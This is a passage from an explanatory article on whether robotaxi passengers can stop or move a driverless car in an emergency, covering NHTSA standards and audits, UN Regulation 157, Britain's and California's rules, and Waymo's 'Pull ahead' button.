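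An instruction to clear an area could also send a car away from a waiting passenger who has no other way to escape.

At the federal level, NHTSA sent developers a letter on 8 July 2026 about interference with emergency crews. The letter can put pressure on a company, but it does not set a technical standard for its cars. California's freeway ban on Waymo has had a more immediate effect.

Federal vehicle standards have traditionally assumed a human driver. One, for example, requires a foot control for the main brakes. A manufacturer can ask for an exemption, which normally covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. In 2022, NHTSA adapted its crash-protection standards for vehicles without manual controls. In September 2025, the transport department announced plans to change the standards for gear selectors, windscreen wipers and defrosters, and lights.

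For a car that drives itself, it makes sense to drop requirements for equipment that nobody uses, such as a steering wheel that doesn't respond to the passenger, which adds cost without helping in a flood. But a brake pedal also gives a person direct access to the brakes, and a rule that removes the pedal without requiring a stop control would let the company decide whether riders have that access. The Cybercab, which NHTSA began auditing in September 2026, is a good test of the issue because its riders have a Stop button that requests a pull-over and a lever that may stop the car in its lane, but nothing that acts like a brake pedal.

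### No right to make the car move

A passenger in a stationary robotaxi has no right under UN Regulation 157, Britain's Act or California's responder rules to make the vehicle move, even if a fire is approaching from behind. The UN regulation's override rules are for the driver of a Level 3 car. Britain's Act would make a licensed operator responsible for overseeing the journey, but would not let the passenger order the car to leave. California's rules would require the company to answer a firefighter within 30 seconds, but the passenger has no equivalent guarantee.

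Waymo's "Pull ahead" button comes closest to such a control. A rider at the drop-off point can ask the car to continue to the next permitted stopping place, for safety or convenience, and can approve or cancel the new location. A similar control could have helped Amy Gutiérrez when her car stood at a flooded junction in San Francisco. But Waymo describes the button as a feature for the end of a trip, not for a car stuck on the way.

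Extending the button to stranded cars would be a modest change. It would let a passenger request another attempt without waiting for remote staff. The software would still choose the path and avoid people, so the button would not help a rider surrounded by attackers. The software could also reject the request, and a regulator that wanted some requests to be binding would have to specify when the car must carry them out.
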